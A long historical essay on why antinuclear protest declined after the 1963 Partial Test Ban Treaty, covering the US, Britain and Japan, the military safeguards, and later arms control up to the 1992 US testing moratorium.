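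The major American escalation in Vietnam began in February 1965, too late to have started the decline. By then the Student Peace Union had dissolved and reappeared in a weaker form, and Eugene Rabinowitch had noticed more than a year earlier that the public had lost interest.

But students had begun to care about Vietnam earlier than most Americans. The April 1963 issue in which the Student Peace Union called a test ban a "necessary first step" also carried a long article on the "undeclared war" in Vietnam. That October the group joined SDS in protesting a visit by Madame Nhu, the sister-in-law of South Vietnam's president. The Wisconsin students who dropped the nuclear issue that fall did so to organize a similar rally.

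Boyer treats the Wisconsin case as an example of Vietnam replacing the bomb as a cause, but the treaty may have been just as important. *Fall 1963 Spring 1964*, a history of SDS in that school year, says the Student Peace Union was struggling with factional disputes and the easing of tension after the treaty, and agreed to the October protest because it needed a cause. Protests against the war were still small. About 400 people demonstrated at Wisconsin and another 400 at Michigan, and only 35 picketed Madame Nhu's speech at Howard University. In May 1964, an antiwar march in New York drew 1,000 students, a fifth of the number who had protested nuclear testing in Washington two years before.

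Most of the missing students did not join SDS either. It had 610 members in October 1963 and almost a thousand by the end of the school year. Even if every new member had come from the Student Peace Union, they would have made up only about one in nine of the 3,500 members it had at its height. Others went into civil rights work, which did not require joining SDS. Many probably graduated. A student group loses perhaps a quarter of its members that way every year, so it can shrink quickly if new students see no reason to join, even if no old members change their minds.

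### Britain

CND was in difficulty well before the treaty. Many of its supporters hoped to win over the Labour Party, then in opposition, so that a future Labour government would adopt their policy. They seemed to have succeeded in October 1960, when Labour's annual conference voted for Britain to give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally. But the party's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, promised to fight the decision, and a year later the conference reversed it, leaving CND without its most plausible way of changing government policy.

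The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) had also divided over methods. In 1960 its president, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, helped found the Committee of 100, which organized mass civil disobedience. CND's chairman, Canon John Collins, thought that breaking the law would put off the public and the Labour Party, and Russell resigned as president that autumn. In September 1961 police arrested more than 1,300 people at a sit-down in Trafalgar Square. The committee could not keep up protests on that scale, and several of its organizers went to prison.

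The Cuban missile crisis also made it harder for CND to argue that giving up British bombs would make the world much safer, because Washington and Moscow settled it within two weeks and without Britain. In 1964 CND replaced its four-day Easter march with a one-day event, so the growth in antinuclear marches worldwide between 1962 and 1964 probably came from other countries. Labour won the general election in October 1964 but kept the Polaris missile submarines that the previous government had ordered, which disappointed CND members who had worked for a Labour victory.

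In the passage that Boyer quotes, Nigel Young attributes CND's eclipse to the growing protests against the war in Indochina. The war evidently drew activists away even in Britain, which sent no combat troops to Vietnam. But CND had already been declining since 1961. The 1963 treaty therefore could not have started the decline, though it may have sped it up by ending the fallout that had worried CND's less committed supporters.

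### Japan

In Japan, the test ban treaty set off a fight within Gensuikyo, the national council against nuclear weapons. Gensuikyo presented itself as nonpartisan, and in its early years conservatives had supported it along with the left. The conservatives withdrew after it joined the mass protests of 1960 against Japan's security treaty with the United States, and the Communist and Socialist parties then competed for control. The Socialists opposed nuclear testing by any country, but when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the Communists refused to condemn it, arguing that a communist country was entitled to the bomb if the United States had it.

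The Partial Test Ban Treaty made this dispute worse because the Soviet Union signed it and China denounced it as a fraud. The Japanese Communists took China's side. Gensuikyo's annual world conference met in Hiroshima in the first week of August 1963, as the foreign ministers were signing the treaty in Moscow. The Socialists and their trade-union allies wanted the conference to oppose every country's tests and to welcome the treaty. The Communists would not agree, and the Socialists pulled out. In 1964 the Communist Party expelled one of its members of parliament, Yoshio Shiga, for voting to ratify the treaty, and it defended China's first nuclear test that October. The Socialists and their allies founded a rival council, Gensuikin, in 1965.

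The treaty hardly reassured Japanese activists. They disagreed about it so strongly that they could no longer share an organization, and both councils kept campaigning. But the split weakened the movement, because the original petition had attracted people of every political opinion, and anyone who wanted to join after 1965 had to choose between two councils with ties to rival parties. An agreement can therefore damage a movement without making anyone feel safer, if it forces members to take sides on a question they had been avoiding.

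The two parties had disagreed about Soviet tests since 1961, and China's test would have forced the same choice in 1964, so the treaty was not the underlying cause.

### How much the treaty explains

The dates rule out some explanations for some parts of the decline:

| Event | Date | What it could help explain | What it cannot explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANE's purge | 1960 | SANE's shortage of young members | The growth of other American groups until 1963 |
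| CND's setbacks | 1960–62 | CND's decline | The decline in other countries |
| Growth of the US civil rights movement | 1963 | The loss of American student activists | The decline in Britain and Japan |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | August–October 1963 | The fall in American attention and student activism; the timing of the Japanese split | CND's earlier troubles |
| US escalation in Vietnam | From February 1965 | SANE's change of direction; the final fading of CND | The American decline of 1963–64 |

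The treaty is the best explanation for the start of the American decline. The tests of 1961 and 1962 had brought thousands of new people into the campaign. If the Moscow talks had failed and the superpowers had continued testing in the atmosphere, the campaign would probably have kept going through 1964, even with the civil rights movement competing for students. The escalation in Vietnam would still have come in 1965, and SANE would still have had to decide how to respond. Since SANE turned to the war in 1965 and 1966, the treaty probably brought the American decline forward by one to three years.

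Vietnam does more to explain how deep the decline became. In *The Nuclear Threat Ignored*, Wittner blames the politics and culture of the late 1960s for the near disappearance of antinuclear protest. The war drew away the most committed activists, including many who had never thought the treaty was enough. But Americans still rallied against ABMs in 1969, when more than half a million American troops were in Vietnam, because the government had a specific plan that they could try to stop. If open-air tests had continued, people would have had something to oppose throughout the war, and parents worried about fallout in milk might have stayed active even as students left. The treaty therefore made the decline deeper than the war alone would have.

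The length of the quiet is harder to explain. American troops left Vietnam in 1973 and Saigon fell in April 1975, but Boyer's witnesses were still complaining of public indifference in 1975 and 1976. Concern should have recovered sooner if the war had only been crowding out the nuclear issue. The International Disarmament Institute dates the renewal of organizing to the late 1970s and mentions a successful disarmament rally at the United Nations in May 1978. The war probably caused part of the delay by damaging SANE and similar groups, which had lost leaders and members they could not quickly replace.

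The treaty also contributed to the delay, because it outlasted the war and kept American tests out of sight. Later arms agreements and better relations with the Soviet Union may have mattered just as much by then. The treaty was still in force in the early 1980s, when millions of Americans supported the Nuclear Freeze, a campaign for a mutual halt to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The treaty had removed the easiest way to interest people in the arms race, but they could still become interested for other reasons.

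## What the military and the public each got from ratification

In the Senate hearings on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, most of the warnings that it would lull Americans came from its critics. They feared that the public would stop paying for nuclear weapons, not that it would stop protesting against them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, had the same worry, and they obtained the four safeguards in return for supporting the treaty. Supporters of disarmament obtained nothing similar, although it was their cause that the public soon forgot.

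### Warnings of euphoria

Robert Strausz-Hupé, who had argued for policies to free Eastern Europe from Soviet domination, told senators that one of the treaty's greatest dangers was "the psychological atmosphere which it has generated." He feared people would think they were moving step by step into détente. Lewis Strauss, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that hopeful majorities had too often welcomed a pact as "peace in our time" when it was "a first step on the path to disaster." Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, collected these remarks in Arms Control Wonk's *Lulling and Stifling* (2014) and notes that hawks made the same complaint about later treaties.

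Some opponents cared more about the weapons. According to Time, Edward Teller's main objection was that the treaty would keep the United States from perfecting a missile defense. General Thomas Power, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, testified in a closed session without telling the Pentagon's civilian leaders beforehand. Senator John Stennis said afterward that Power doubted whether the United States "can or would" keep its nuclear superiority under the treaty. Power's objection was therefore only partly technical, because doubting that the country would keep its lead is a version of the lulling argument.

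The Joint Chiefs of Staff adopted their position on August 12 in the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, presented it to the Senate two days later. They listed several technical drawbacks. For example, the Soviet Union probably led in very powerful weapons, and the treaty would stop the United States from catching up. But they wrote that their most serious reservations had more to do with "fear of a euphoria in the West which will eventually reduce our vigilance."

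The chiefs expected the treaty to lull people into relaxing too much about the Soviet Union, while Boyer and Wittner later complained that people had relaxed too much about the bomb. Polls from the months after the signing don't clearly show either kind of euphoria.

### How the chiefs came to support the treaty

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed test bans for years. On July 16, 1963, the day after the Moscow talks opened, they approved a paper stating that only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could justify a partial ban. Less than four weeks later they endorsed one. Walter Poole writes in the chiefs' official history for 1961–1964 that it would be very difficult to find another case of them reversing themselves so abruptly.

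Several things had changed. The negotiators had included a clause that let a party withdraw on 90 days' notice, which the chiefs had wanted. On July 24 President Kennedy told them to judge the treaty on the broadest considerations, not just military ones, and assured them that he could not reduce military readiness. They then questioned the director of the CIA, the heads of the weapons laboratories and other officials, and the answers mostly eased their worries about Soviet cheating. They also hoped the treaty would further divide the Soviet Union from China. Taylor, whom Kennedy trusted, drafted an endorsement conditional on the safeguards, and the other chiefs approved it after a day of discussion.

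Not all military leaders became enthusiastic about the treaty. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force told the senators he probably would have opposed it if the negotiators had not already initialed it.

On September 9 the Senate leaders of both parties, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, suggested that Kennedy put his assurances in writing. His reply, the *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), gave "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" on eight points, four of which matched the chiefs' safeguards.

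### The four safeguards

The chiefs asked for "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests to improve American weapons. Kennedy promised to carry them out "vigorously and diligently" and to provide the equipment, staff and money. The government kept that promise, exploding 250 devices in the five years from 1964. The safeguards can't account for all of the more than 700 underground tests that Krepon attributes to them over the life of the program, because the United States was already testing underground when Kennedy wrote his letter and would surely have continued to some extent without a formal promise.

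The chiefs also wanted modern weapons laboratories that could "attract, retain" and keep using good scientists. Even with steady budgets, the laboratories might have lost ambitious physicists if a treaty made the field seem to be closing down. Kennedy promised "strong weapons laboratories in a vigorous program of weapons development." Los Alamos and Livermore, the two main design laboratories, kept producing new warheads. Livermore designed the warheads for Minuteman III and Poseidon, the first American missiles with MIRVs.

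A third safeguard was readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere. The chiefs worried less about secret Soviet tests than about the Soviet Union openly renouncing the treaty and immediately beginning a large series of explosions. Something similar had happened when the moratorium ended in 1961. After the treaty, the government kept Johnston Island in the Pacific available as a test base and fitted out three large jets as flying laboratories. It never resumed atmospheric testing, and scientists borrowed the jets to study solar eclipses.

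The last safeguard was better detection of other countries' tests. Kennedy promised to expand and improve the monitoring system, and on October 17, 1963, a week after the treaty took effect, the United States launched its first pair of Vela satellites, which watched for nuclear explosions in space. In 1965 it completed an array of more than 500 seismometers in Montana to detect underground explosions. But the Vela program had begun in 1959, so this safeguard, too, protected work already in progress.

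Better detection was the only safeguard that could also help supporters of a comprehensive test ban, because it reduced the need for the inspections that had blocked such a ban. According to Poole, Vela program research had shown by 1962 that American scientists could tell underground explosions from earthquakes better than they had thought. The other three safeguards gave more people and institutions a stake in continued testing.

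The chiefs gained a public commitment from Kennedy, who was already doing much of what they asked. Any later president or congressional committee that wanted to cut the test program would have to explain why it was dropping a condition on which the military had accepted the treaty. The arrangement also became a model for President Clinton, who offered six safeguards of his own, including continued funding for the laboratories, when he sought a comprehensive ban in 1995.

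### Did arms control weaken the defense effort?

The chiefs' fear was reasonable in principle. If a treaty makes an enemy look less threatening, voters may want to spend less on defense. But the government may also spend more on whatever the treaty permits, to win over opponents, insure against cheating or strengthen its position in the next negotiation. The safeguards served the first two purposes.

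Sean Lynn-Jones studied both effects in "Lulling and Stimulating Effects of Arms Control," a chapter in Carnesale and Haass's *Superpower Arms Control* (1987). The evidence did not support the critics' warnings. On whether arms control agreements lull the United States into spending less on defense, the *Foreign Affairs* review of the book concluded, "Not by the book's evidence—quite the contrary." The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the research, which might suggest a bias toward treaties, but the agency's director in those years, Kenneth Adelman, was skeptical of them.

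The budget after 1963 fits this conclusion fairly well. American defense spending fell from $54.8 billion in fiscal year 1964 to $50.6 billion in 1965, then rose to $81.9 billion by 1968 because of the Vietnam War. The 8 percent drop was about what the chiefs had feared, but the big missile program of the early 1960s was nearing completion, so spending would probably have fallen anyway. The war makes it impossible to say how long the drop would have lasted.

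Longer historical records also suggest that treaties have at most a brief effect on military budgets. Koubi (1994), in *Military Buildups and Arms-Control Agreements*, used data from 1816 to 1992 and found that governments tended to make agreements when their military buildups were already slowing. Spending did not stay lower beyond the short run. A statistical thesis, *Arms control agreements*, puts the period of restraint at about three years. Since the slowdown usually came first, the agreements may not have caused even this restraint. Koubi also found that international conflicts became less frequent after agreements. If the agreements caused this decline, it would be a more important benefit than lower spending.

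Poole concludes that none of the dire consequences the chiefs had warned about happened. The safeguards may have prevented them, though any American program would have had difficulty preventing Soviet cheating or a sudden Soviet withdrawal.

These studies concern governments and their budgets, so they don't show whether treaties lulled antinuclear activists. An agreement could easily affect the two groups differently. Military planners are paid to keep thinking about the Soviet Union after a treaty, and weapons laboratories have a budget to defend every year, but a volunteer in SANE could just stop going to meetings.

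### Edelman's theory of symbolic reassurance

The political scientist Murray Edelman described a similar imbalance in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), drawing many of his examples from American regulation of business. When Congress passes a well-publicized law against monopolies, for example, a large and unorganized public loses interest because it takes the law as a sign that the government has dealt with the problem. The companies keep their lawyers and lobbyists at work, learn exactly how officials apply the law, and often end up with most of what they wanted.

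Edelman called this "symbolic reassurance". Official acts calm the public but leave the distribution of real benefits largely unchanged. He thought this was most likely when many people share a vague worry and have little precise information. Small, well-organized groups that know exactly what they want are harder to satisfy with symbols and tend to get tangible benefits such as money or power.

The theory fits some of the groups involved in the treaty better than others:

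| Group | What it wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs and weapons laboratories | Freedom and money to keep improving weapons | Legal underground tests and four programs that the president promised in writing |
| Parents worried about fallout | An end to open-air tests | A binding ban on them, which the superpowers kept |
| Supporters of disarmament | An end to all tests, then fewer weapons | A statement of intent without a date |

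The chiefs and the disarmament supporters fared about as Edelman would predict, but the parents did not. They got cleaner air, which is as tangible as a laboratory, and everyone shared in it, including people who had never signed a petition. Kennedy also stressed this benefit to the public. In *The President's News Conference* of September 12, 1963, he spoke of what the treaty would do for "our children and children's children."

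SANE had experienced leaders and prominent scientists on its side, and Norman Cousins was planning the ratification campaign with the White House, so the disarmament supporters were not the scattered, ill-informed public that Edelman had in mind. They got less than the chiefs because their bargaining position was weaker. The chiefs could credibly threaten to oppose the treaty, while SANE had demanded a test ban since 1957 and could hardly threaten to fight one now. Kennedy therefore had good reason to make concessions to the people whose support was in doubt and to take the campaigners' support for granted.

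This explanation holds even if no one was deceived. Kennedy described the treaty fairly modestly, as a "small step towards peace." In his message to the Senate, which Time excerpted, he wrote that it would "inhibit, though it does not prohibit, the nuclear arms race." He also made the safeguards public, so anyone who followed the news closely in September 1963 could have learned that he intended to keep testing vigorously.

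But some of the official language encouraged larger hopes. The word "inhibit" was too generous for a treaty that put no limit on weapons. In *Statement by the President Following the Senate Vote*, Kennedy called the result "a welcome culmination" of the effort to lead the world back to the path of peace, which sounds more like an ending than a small step. I. F. Stone had greeted the treaty by writing that peace had broken out, but by 1970 he had turned against it. In *The New York Review of Books* that year, he described disarmament negotiations as "a theater of delusion" and the treaty as the outstanding example.

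Cleaner air, the public's main benefit from the treaty, may also have helped the military. *Arms Control and German Fears* (1987), a Los Angeles Times review of Carnesale and Haass's book, describes the treaty as a kind of pollution law that may have made testing more acceptable by moving it out of sight. If so, the treaty made the first safeguard easier to carry out, because the government could test year after year without frightening parents and the chiefs did not have to defend each new series of explosions in public.

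### What a safeguard for disarmament would have required

In the treaty's preamble, the three governments promised to keep negotiating for an end to all tests, and the first article repeats their hope for a ban that would include underground explosions. But they set no deadline for an agreement and no penalty for failing to reach one.

Kennedy's letter to the senators gave supporters of a comprehensive ban even less encouragement. He hoped that other countries would one day change their policies and make a wider ban possible, and said that underground testing would continue until then. The ban's supporters would have to wait for foreign governments, while the military's programs would begin at once and needed nobody else's consent.

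A promise to the public that matched the chiefs' safeguards would have had to give particular officials a specific task. The most ambitious version would have set a date for the three powers to stop all testing. They might instead have capped the number of underground tests each year, or banned explosions above a certain size and lowered the limit as detection improved. At the least, the president could have agreed to report to Congress every year on what the government had done to achieve a comprehensive ban and what obstacles remained.

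Governments later made some promises of this kind. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. In 1992 Congress restricted American testing and set September 30, 1996, as the date for ending it, unless another country tested after that. The Cold War had ended by 1992, which made a deadline much easier to accept. Most countries signed a comprehensive test ban in 1996, but Wittner recounts that the US Senate rejected it three years later.

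A firm deadline would have met strong opposition in 1963. That spring the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that they opposed any treaty that barred the United States from testing below the level that instruments could detect. They thought the Soviet Union would use such tests to develop new weapons secretly. The two governments also disagreed about inspections, and a deadline would not have settled that dispute. If the deadline had passed without an agreement, both countries would probably have continued testing and blamed each other.

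A missed deadline could still have helped campaigners by giving newspapers a reason to mention underground testing again and SANE a broken promise to protest. In the preamble, governments promised only to keep negotiating, so they could say at any time that they were still trying.

### Could the treaty have passed without the safeguards?

Defenders of the bargain can reply that the alternative was no treaty. Kennedy took the chiefs' opposition seriously. On July 9, before the Moscow talks began, he discussed it privately with Taylor, McNamara and Vice President Johnson in a taped meeting later released by the JFK Library (2007). He promised Taylor that the chiefs would have their "full day in court" before the Senate. Poole judges that their eventual testimony for the treaty was instrumental in removing the remaining doubts.

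With the chiefs' endorsement and Kennedy's letter, the treaty got 80 votes from the 99 senators voting, 14 more than the 66 it needed. Thomas Kuchel, a Republican from California, had asked one scientific witness how a senator was supposed to decide when scientists disagreed with each other and well-known generals disagreed with the Joint Chiefs. The witness told him to make up his own mind. If the chiefs themselves had opposed the treaty, it is quite possible that 15 senators would have switched their votes and defeated it.

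The safeguards were therefore probably worth accepting to end open-air tests, particularly since the government would have carried out much of the military's program anyway. But the public could perhaps have received a guarantee too. A deadline for ending all tests might have lost the treaty its majority, but a yearly public report on progress toward that goal would have taken nothing from the chiefs and probably would not have lost 15 votes.

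## What arms control achieved with and without mass pressure

A yearly report on progress toward a comprehensive test ban would have mattered only if enough people had read it and complained. The argument's fourth premise is that continued public pressure would have further reduced the danger from nuclear weapons. The best way to test this is to compare periods with different levels of protest. Few people protested against nuclear weapons between 1964 and 1979. Millions did in the early 1980s, and a smaller campaign then opposed nuclear testing until 1992. If the premise is true, governments should have accepted stricter limits when more people were demanding them.

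### Agreements of the quiet years

The superpowers signed more nuclear agreements in the quiet years than in the years of protest before them. Some only kept weapons out of places where neither side had much use for them, such as orbit and the seabed. Four others dealt with more important matters:

| Agreement | What it limited | What it left free |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | The size of the five existing arsenals |
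| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defenses, to two sites per country (one from 1974) with 100 interceptors each | Offensive missiles |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines, for five years | Bombers, the number of warheads per missile, and most modernization |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Any number of smaller tests |

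The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably reduced the danger more than any other arms control agreement. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The superpowers did not need marchers to persuade them, because both gained from stopping other countries from getting the bomb. Countries without it wanted something in return and got Article VI, in which every party promises to negotiate "in good faith" toward an end to the arms race "at an early date." *On Theories of Change* (Williams, 2026) calls the article "noticeably vague" because it has no timeline and commits governments only to pursue negotiations. The preamble to the Partial Test Ban Treaty had the same weakness.

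SALT I, the agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. Launchers were easy to check because satellites could photograph missile silos and submarine yards. The photographs could not show how many warheads a missile carried, which helps explain why the agreement did not limit multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs).

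The United States and the Soviet Union could have banned flight tests of missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs), which radar can track from outside a country, before both had working designs. In 1970 the US Senate passed a nonbinding resolution asking both sides to suspend work on new strategic weapons while they negotiated. The Nixon administration began deploying MIRVs a few months later. If larger protests could have changed any decision of these years, the decision to go ahead with MIRVs is a good candidate, though it would have been hard to draw large crowds over such a technical issue.

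The 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear tests to ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. This was three times the force of the average underground test, so both countries could continue most of their testing. Even so, the treaty was in "limbo" in the Senate during the Reagan years because of arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. The Senate approved it only in 1990, after American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites.

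### Why no comprehensive test ban followed

The dispute over inspections that had prevented a comprehensive test ban in 1963 continued for years, and the weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to test. President Carter came closest to overcoming both problems. American, British and Soviet negotiators began talks in 1977. Like Khrushchev in 1962, the Soviet leaders accepted monitoring stations on their territory and, in principle, some visits by inspectors.

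By then the main resistance was in Washington. In 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore told Carter that they could not vouch for the reliability of American warheads without testing them. The Joint Chiefs objected too. Carter retreated from a permanent ban on testing to a five-year ban, and then to a three-year ban. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended any remaining chance of an agreement. The talks ended in 1980, and Reagan chose not to resume them.

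The failure of Carter's test ban talks is the best evidence from the quiet years for the fourth premise. Carter wanted a ban and the Soviet Union was willing to accept some inspection, but the weapons laboratories, which Kennedy had promised in 1963 to keep strong, argued against it. SANE and its allies were too weak to do Carter much political harm if he backed away. A strong movement might have kept the talks moving in 1978, but it would have had to win quickly, because the Senate would not have approved any treaty with the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan. Carter had to shelve SALT II, which he had already signed.

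### The ABM dispute of 1969

One protest in the middle of the quiet years did affect policy. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced a limited ABM system to protect American cities against a small Chinese attack. The Army planned to put the interceptors, which carried nuclear warheads, near the cities they would defend. People in the suburbs of Boston, Chicago and Seattle learned that hydrogen bombs might soon be based near their homes.

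Physicists from Argonne National Laboratory, outside Chicago, helped organize the local opposition. In 1968, Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin argued that an attacker could confuse the system with cheap decoys or blind its radars by exploding a warhead high above them. Residents who simply didn't want the missiles nearby could therefore quote some of the country's best-known physicists, and skeptical senators had support from voters.

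The Nixon administration stopped work on the city sites in February 1969. A month later it announced that the interceptors would protect missile silos instead, starting in Montana and North Dakota. This addressed suburban residents' complaint and let the program continue, much as moving tests underground had addressed parents' worries about milk. But the experts kept opposing the system, and in August an amendment to stop it failed in the Senate on a 50 to 50 tie.

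The ABM Treaty followed three years later. Opponents of the system could argue that Nixon gave up little by signing, because Congress would never have paid for a nationwide defense. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin had rejected limits on missile defense in 1967, however, and Nixon's officials thought the Soviet Union changed its mind because the United States had started to build a system. Both accounts are plausible, and both could be true if the program worried Moscow but had weak enough support in Congress that Nixon wanted a deal. The United States finished a single site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it down within months.

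### Why protest revived

By the late 1970s activists had more time for nuclear weapons, because the Vietnam War had ended in 1975. Many had spent the years since then opposing nuclear power plants, which gave local groups something nearby to organize against. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 brought back the fear of radiation that had driven the campaign against fallout.

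Meanwhile, détente was collapsing. The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit any city in Western Europe. In December 1979 the NATO allies decided to station 572 American cruise and Pershing II missiles there starting in 1983, unless negotiations made them unnecessary. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan two weeks later. Carter then approved a strategy for fighting a limited nuclear war, which leaked almost immediately (Maar, *A Force to be Reckoned With*).

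The revival of the anti-nuclear movement began before Reagan took office. The campaign that became the Nuclear Freeze won its first votes on the day he was elected. He took office in January 1981 with plans for a new long-range missile, a new bomber and the largest peacetime defense budget in American history. Members of his administration talked openly about fighting and winning a nuclear war. By the end of his first year, more than half of Americans in a poll Maar cites thought he took nuclear risks.

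### The Nuclear Freeze

In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race," which proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea was easy to explain, and opponents could not fairly call it one-sided disarmament because both countries would have to stop. It also avoided the main defect of the 1963 treaty, since a government that gave up testing, production and deployment together could not move its effort from one to another.

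The peace activist Randall Kehler had already begun collecting signatures in western Massachusetts to put a nuclear freeze measure on the November 1980 ballot, and more than 12,000 people signed. According to Maar, the measure passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Reagan, so its supporters were not all on the left.

The campaign spread through town meetings, churches and professional associations. In April 1982, people in 650 communities attended talks, films and vigils during Ground Zero Week, which a former National Security Council official had organized to teach the public about nuclear war. On June 12, nearly a million people rallied in New York's Central Park. "Until the arms race stops," Forsberg told them, "we will not go home and be quiet." That autumn, voters approved freeze measures in nine of the ten states that held referendums.

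Even so, interest was less widespread than the crowds suggested. In a *Newsweek* poll from March 1982, 60 percent favored a freeze, but 43 percent had not heard of the campaign for one. Judging by Fiske's review of the surveys, many Americans had probably supported the idea for years, and the campaign gave some of them a reason to act on it.

The Reagan White House took the freeze movement seriously. Maar found memos in the Reagan Library in which the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge." Another official, Red Cavaney, advised against attacking the movement's supporters because their moral case was strong. He suggested working through the press and friendly think tanks. James Cicconi, an assistant to the chief of staff, wanted to borrow the word "freeze," which he thought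 would "win the propaganda battle." The administration worried especially about Catholic voters, because the American bishops were preparing a letter that condemned the arms race and talk of winnable wars.

In May 1983 the House of Representatives endorsed a nuclear freeze by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate did not. David Cortright, who ran SANE at the time and had worked for the vote, says in *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban* (2025) that the resolution was nonbinding and full of qualifications, and that it had no effect on policy.

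Maar gives two reasons for the movement's decline. First, politicians used its popularity to win elections and then weakened its demand. Second, in March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles, promising safety without a freeze. Reagan also took a more conciliatory tone toward the Soviet Union in a January 1984 speech, and that November he won 49 states. By the time arms talks resumed in 1985, the American campaign was well past its peak.

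The Nuclear Freeze therefore lost momentum before the superpowers had signed anything. A speech, a research program and the prospect of talks were enough to slow it, which fits Meyer's view that protest declines when the government appears able to manage a problem. This weakens the idea that a treaty is especially good at quieting protest. It also means that a movement can refuse every partial agreement and still fade for much the same reason.

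### How Congress stopped American tests

After the disappointing vote of 1983, part of the movement concentrated on stopping nuclear tests. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev helped by halting Soviet tests in August 1985, on the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and inviting the United States to do the same. In three months, SANE and the freeze campaign collected more than a million signatures for a joint halt. Starting in 1986, thousands of people protested at the Nevada test site, and police arrested many for trespassing.

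Activists had learned that nonbinding resolutions achieved little, so their allies in Congress tried to cut funding for nuclear tests. In 1986 the House voted 234 to 155 to stop funding tests above one kiloton. It passed similar measures in the next two years, but the Senate blocked them all. Gorbachev gave up waiting for the United States to stop testing and resumed Soviet tests in February 1987.

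Protest then spread to the Soviet Union. In 1989 people in Kazakhstan founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, named after the main American and Soviet test sites. In *The Power of Protest*, Wittner (2004) credits the movement with forcing the Soviet sites to close. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test in 1990 and dissolved at the end of 1991.

The American campaign against nuclear testing succeeded in 1992, long after the large demonstrations of the Freeze years had ended. Mike Kopetski, an Oregon congressman who had taken part in the Nevada protests, proposed a one-year halt to nuclear testing. To get it through the Senate, its sponsors recruited James Exon, a hawkish Nebraska Democrat. They shortened the halt to nine months but added requirements to negotiate a test ban and to end testing after 1996. The Senate passed this version 68 to 26.

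President George H. W. Bush opposed the measure, but Cortright recounts that its sponsors had attached it to a spending bill with money for Bush's home state of Texas and had enough votes to override a veto. Bush signed the bill on October 2, 1992, nine days after the last US nuclear test.

Organized pressure clearly mattered. Bush did not want a testing moratorium, but Congress imposed one after seven years of lobbying by the same groups. The House had been willing since 1986, however, and the Senate agreed only after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The campaign made sure a bill was ready by then.

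### Wittner's claim and its critics

Wittner makes the much larger claim that governments left to themselves drift toward nuclear weapons and war, and that mass protest forced them to stop testing, sign treaties and fight their wars without nuclear weapons. He compares leaving the disarmament movement out of a history of nuclear restraint to leaving the civil rights movement out of a history of civil rights laws.

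His best evidence is what officials said in private or wrote later. In October 1983, as protests against the new missiles in Europe peaked, Reagan told his secretary of state that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons if things got "hotter and hotter" and the public was still worried about arms control. In 1989 the next administration wanted to modernize short-range missiles in Europe. Secretary of State James Baker feared another round of protests, later writing that NATO "could not afford another crisis over deploying nuclear weapons," and the United States backed down.

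Protest could also work indirectly. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Wittner says Reagan did this to calm the protests, and most observers thought he expected a refusal. An estimated five million people demonstrated in the autumn of 1983, and the American missiles arrived anyway. But when Gorbachev later accepted the offer, Reagan's officials found they could hardly withdraw it. "We had to take yes for an answer," said Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The resulting 1987 treaty eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers.

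Some of Wittner's other examples fit his claim less well. He credits the movement with helping to bring about SALT I, although it had almost vanished by 1972. He also argues that fear of a public outcry kept the United States from using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. That may be true, and both Richard Nixon and McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, said something like it. But hardly anyone was protesting against nuclear weapons during most of that war. If the public restrained Johnson and Nixon, it did so through an aversion to the bomb that outlasted the marches, along with the enormous protests against the war itself.

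Other historians give the credit to leaders. Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson portray Reagan as a sincere opponent of nuclear weapons who would have sought to abolish them even without public pressure. Maar objects that they neglect the political pressure he was under. The Reykjavik summit in October 1986 partly supports Lettow and the Andersons. Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate their nuclear weapons after Reagan had won his last election and the Freeze had faded. They failed because Reagan would not give up missile defense.

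Verification explains much about which agreements were possible. The superpowers limited launchers in 1972 because satellites could count them. A comprehensive test ban became more realistic as seismologists got better at telling small explosions from earthquakes and the Soviet Union became more willing to let foreigners in. The movement played a small part in improving verification. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with Soviet scientists to install seismometers near the Semipalatinsk test site, something the two governments had failed to do in three decades of negotiation.

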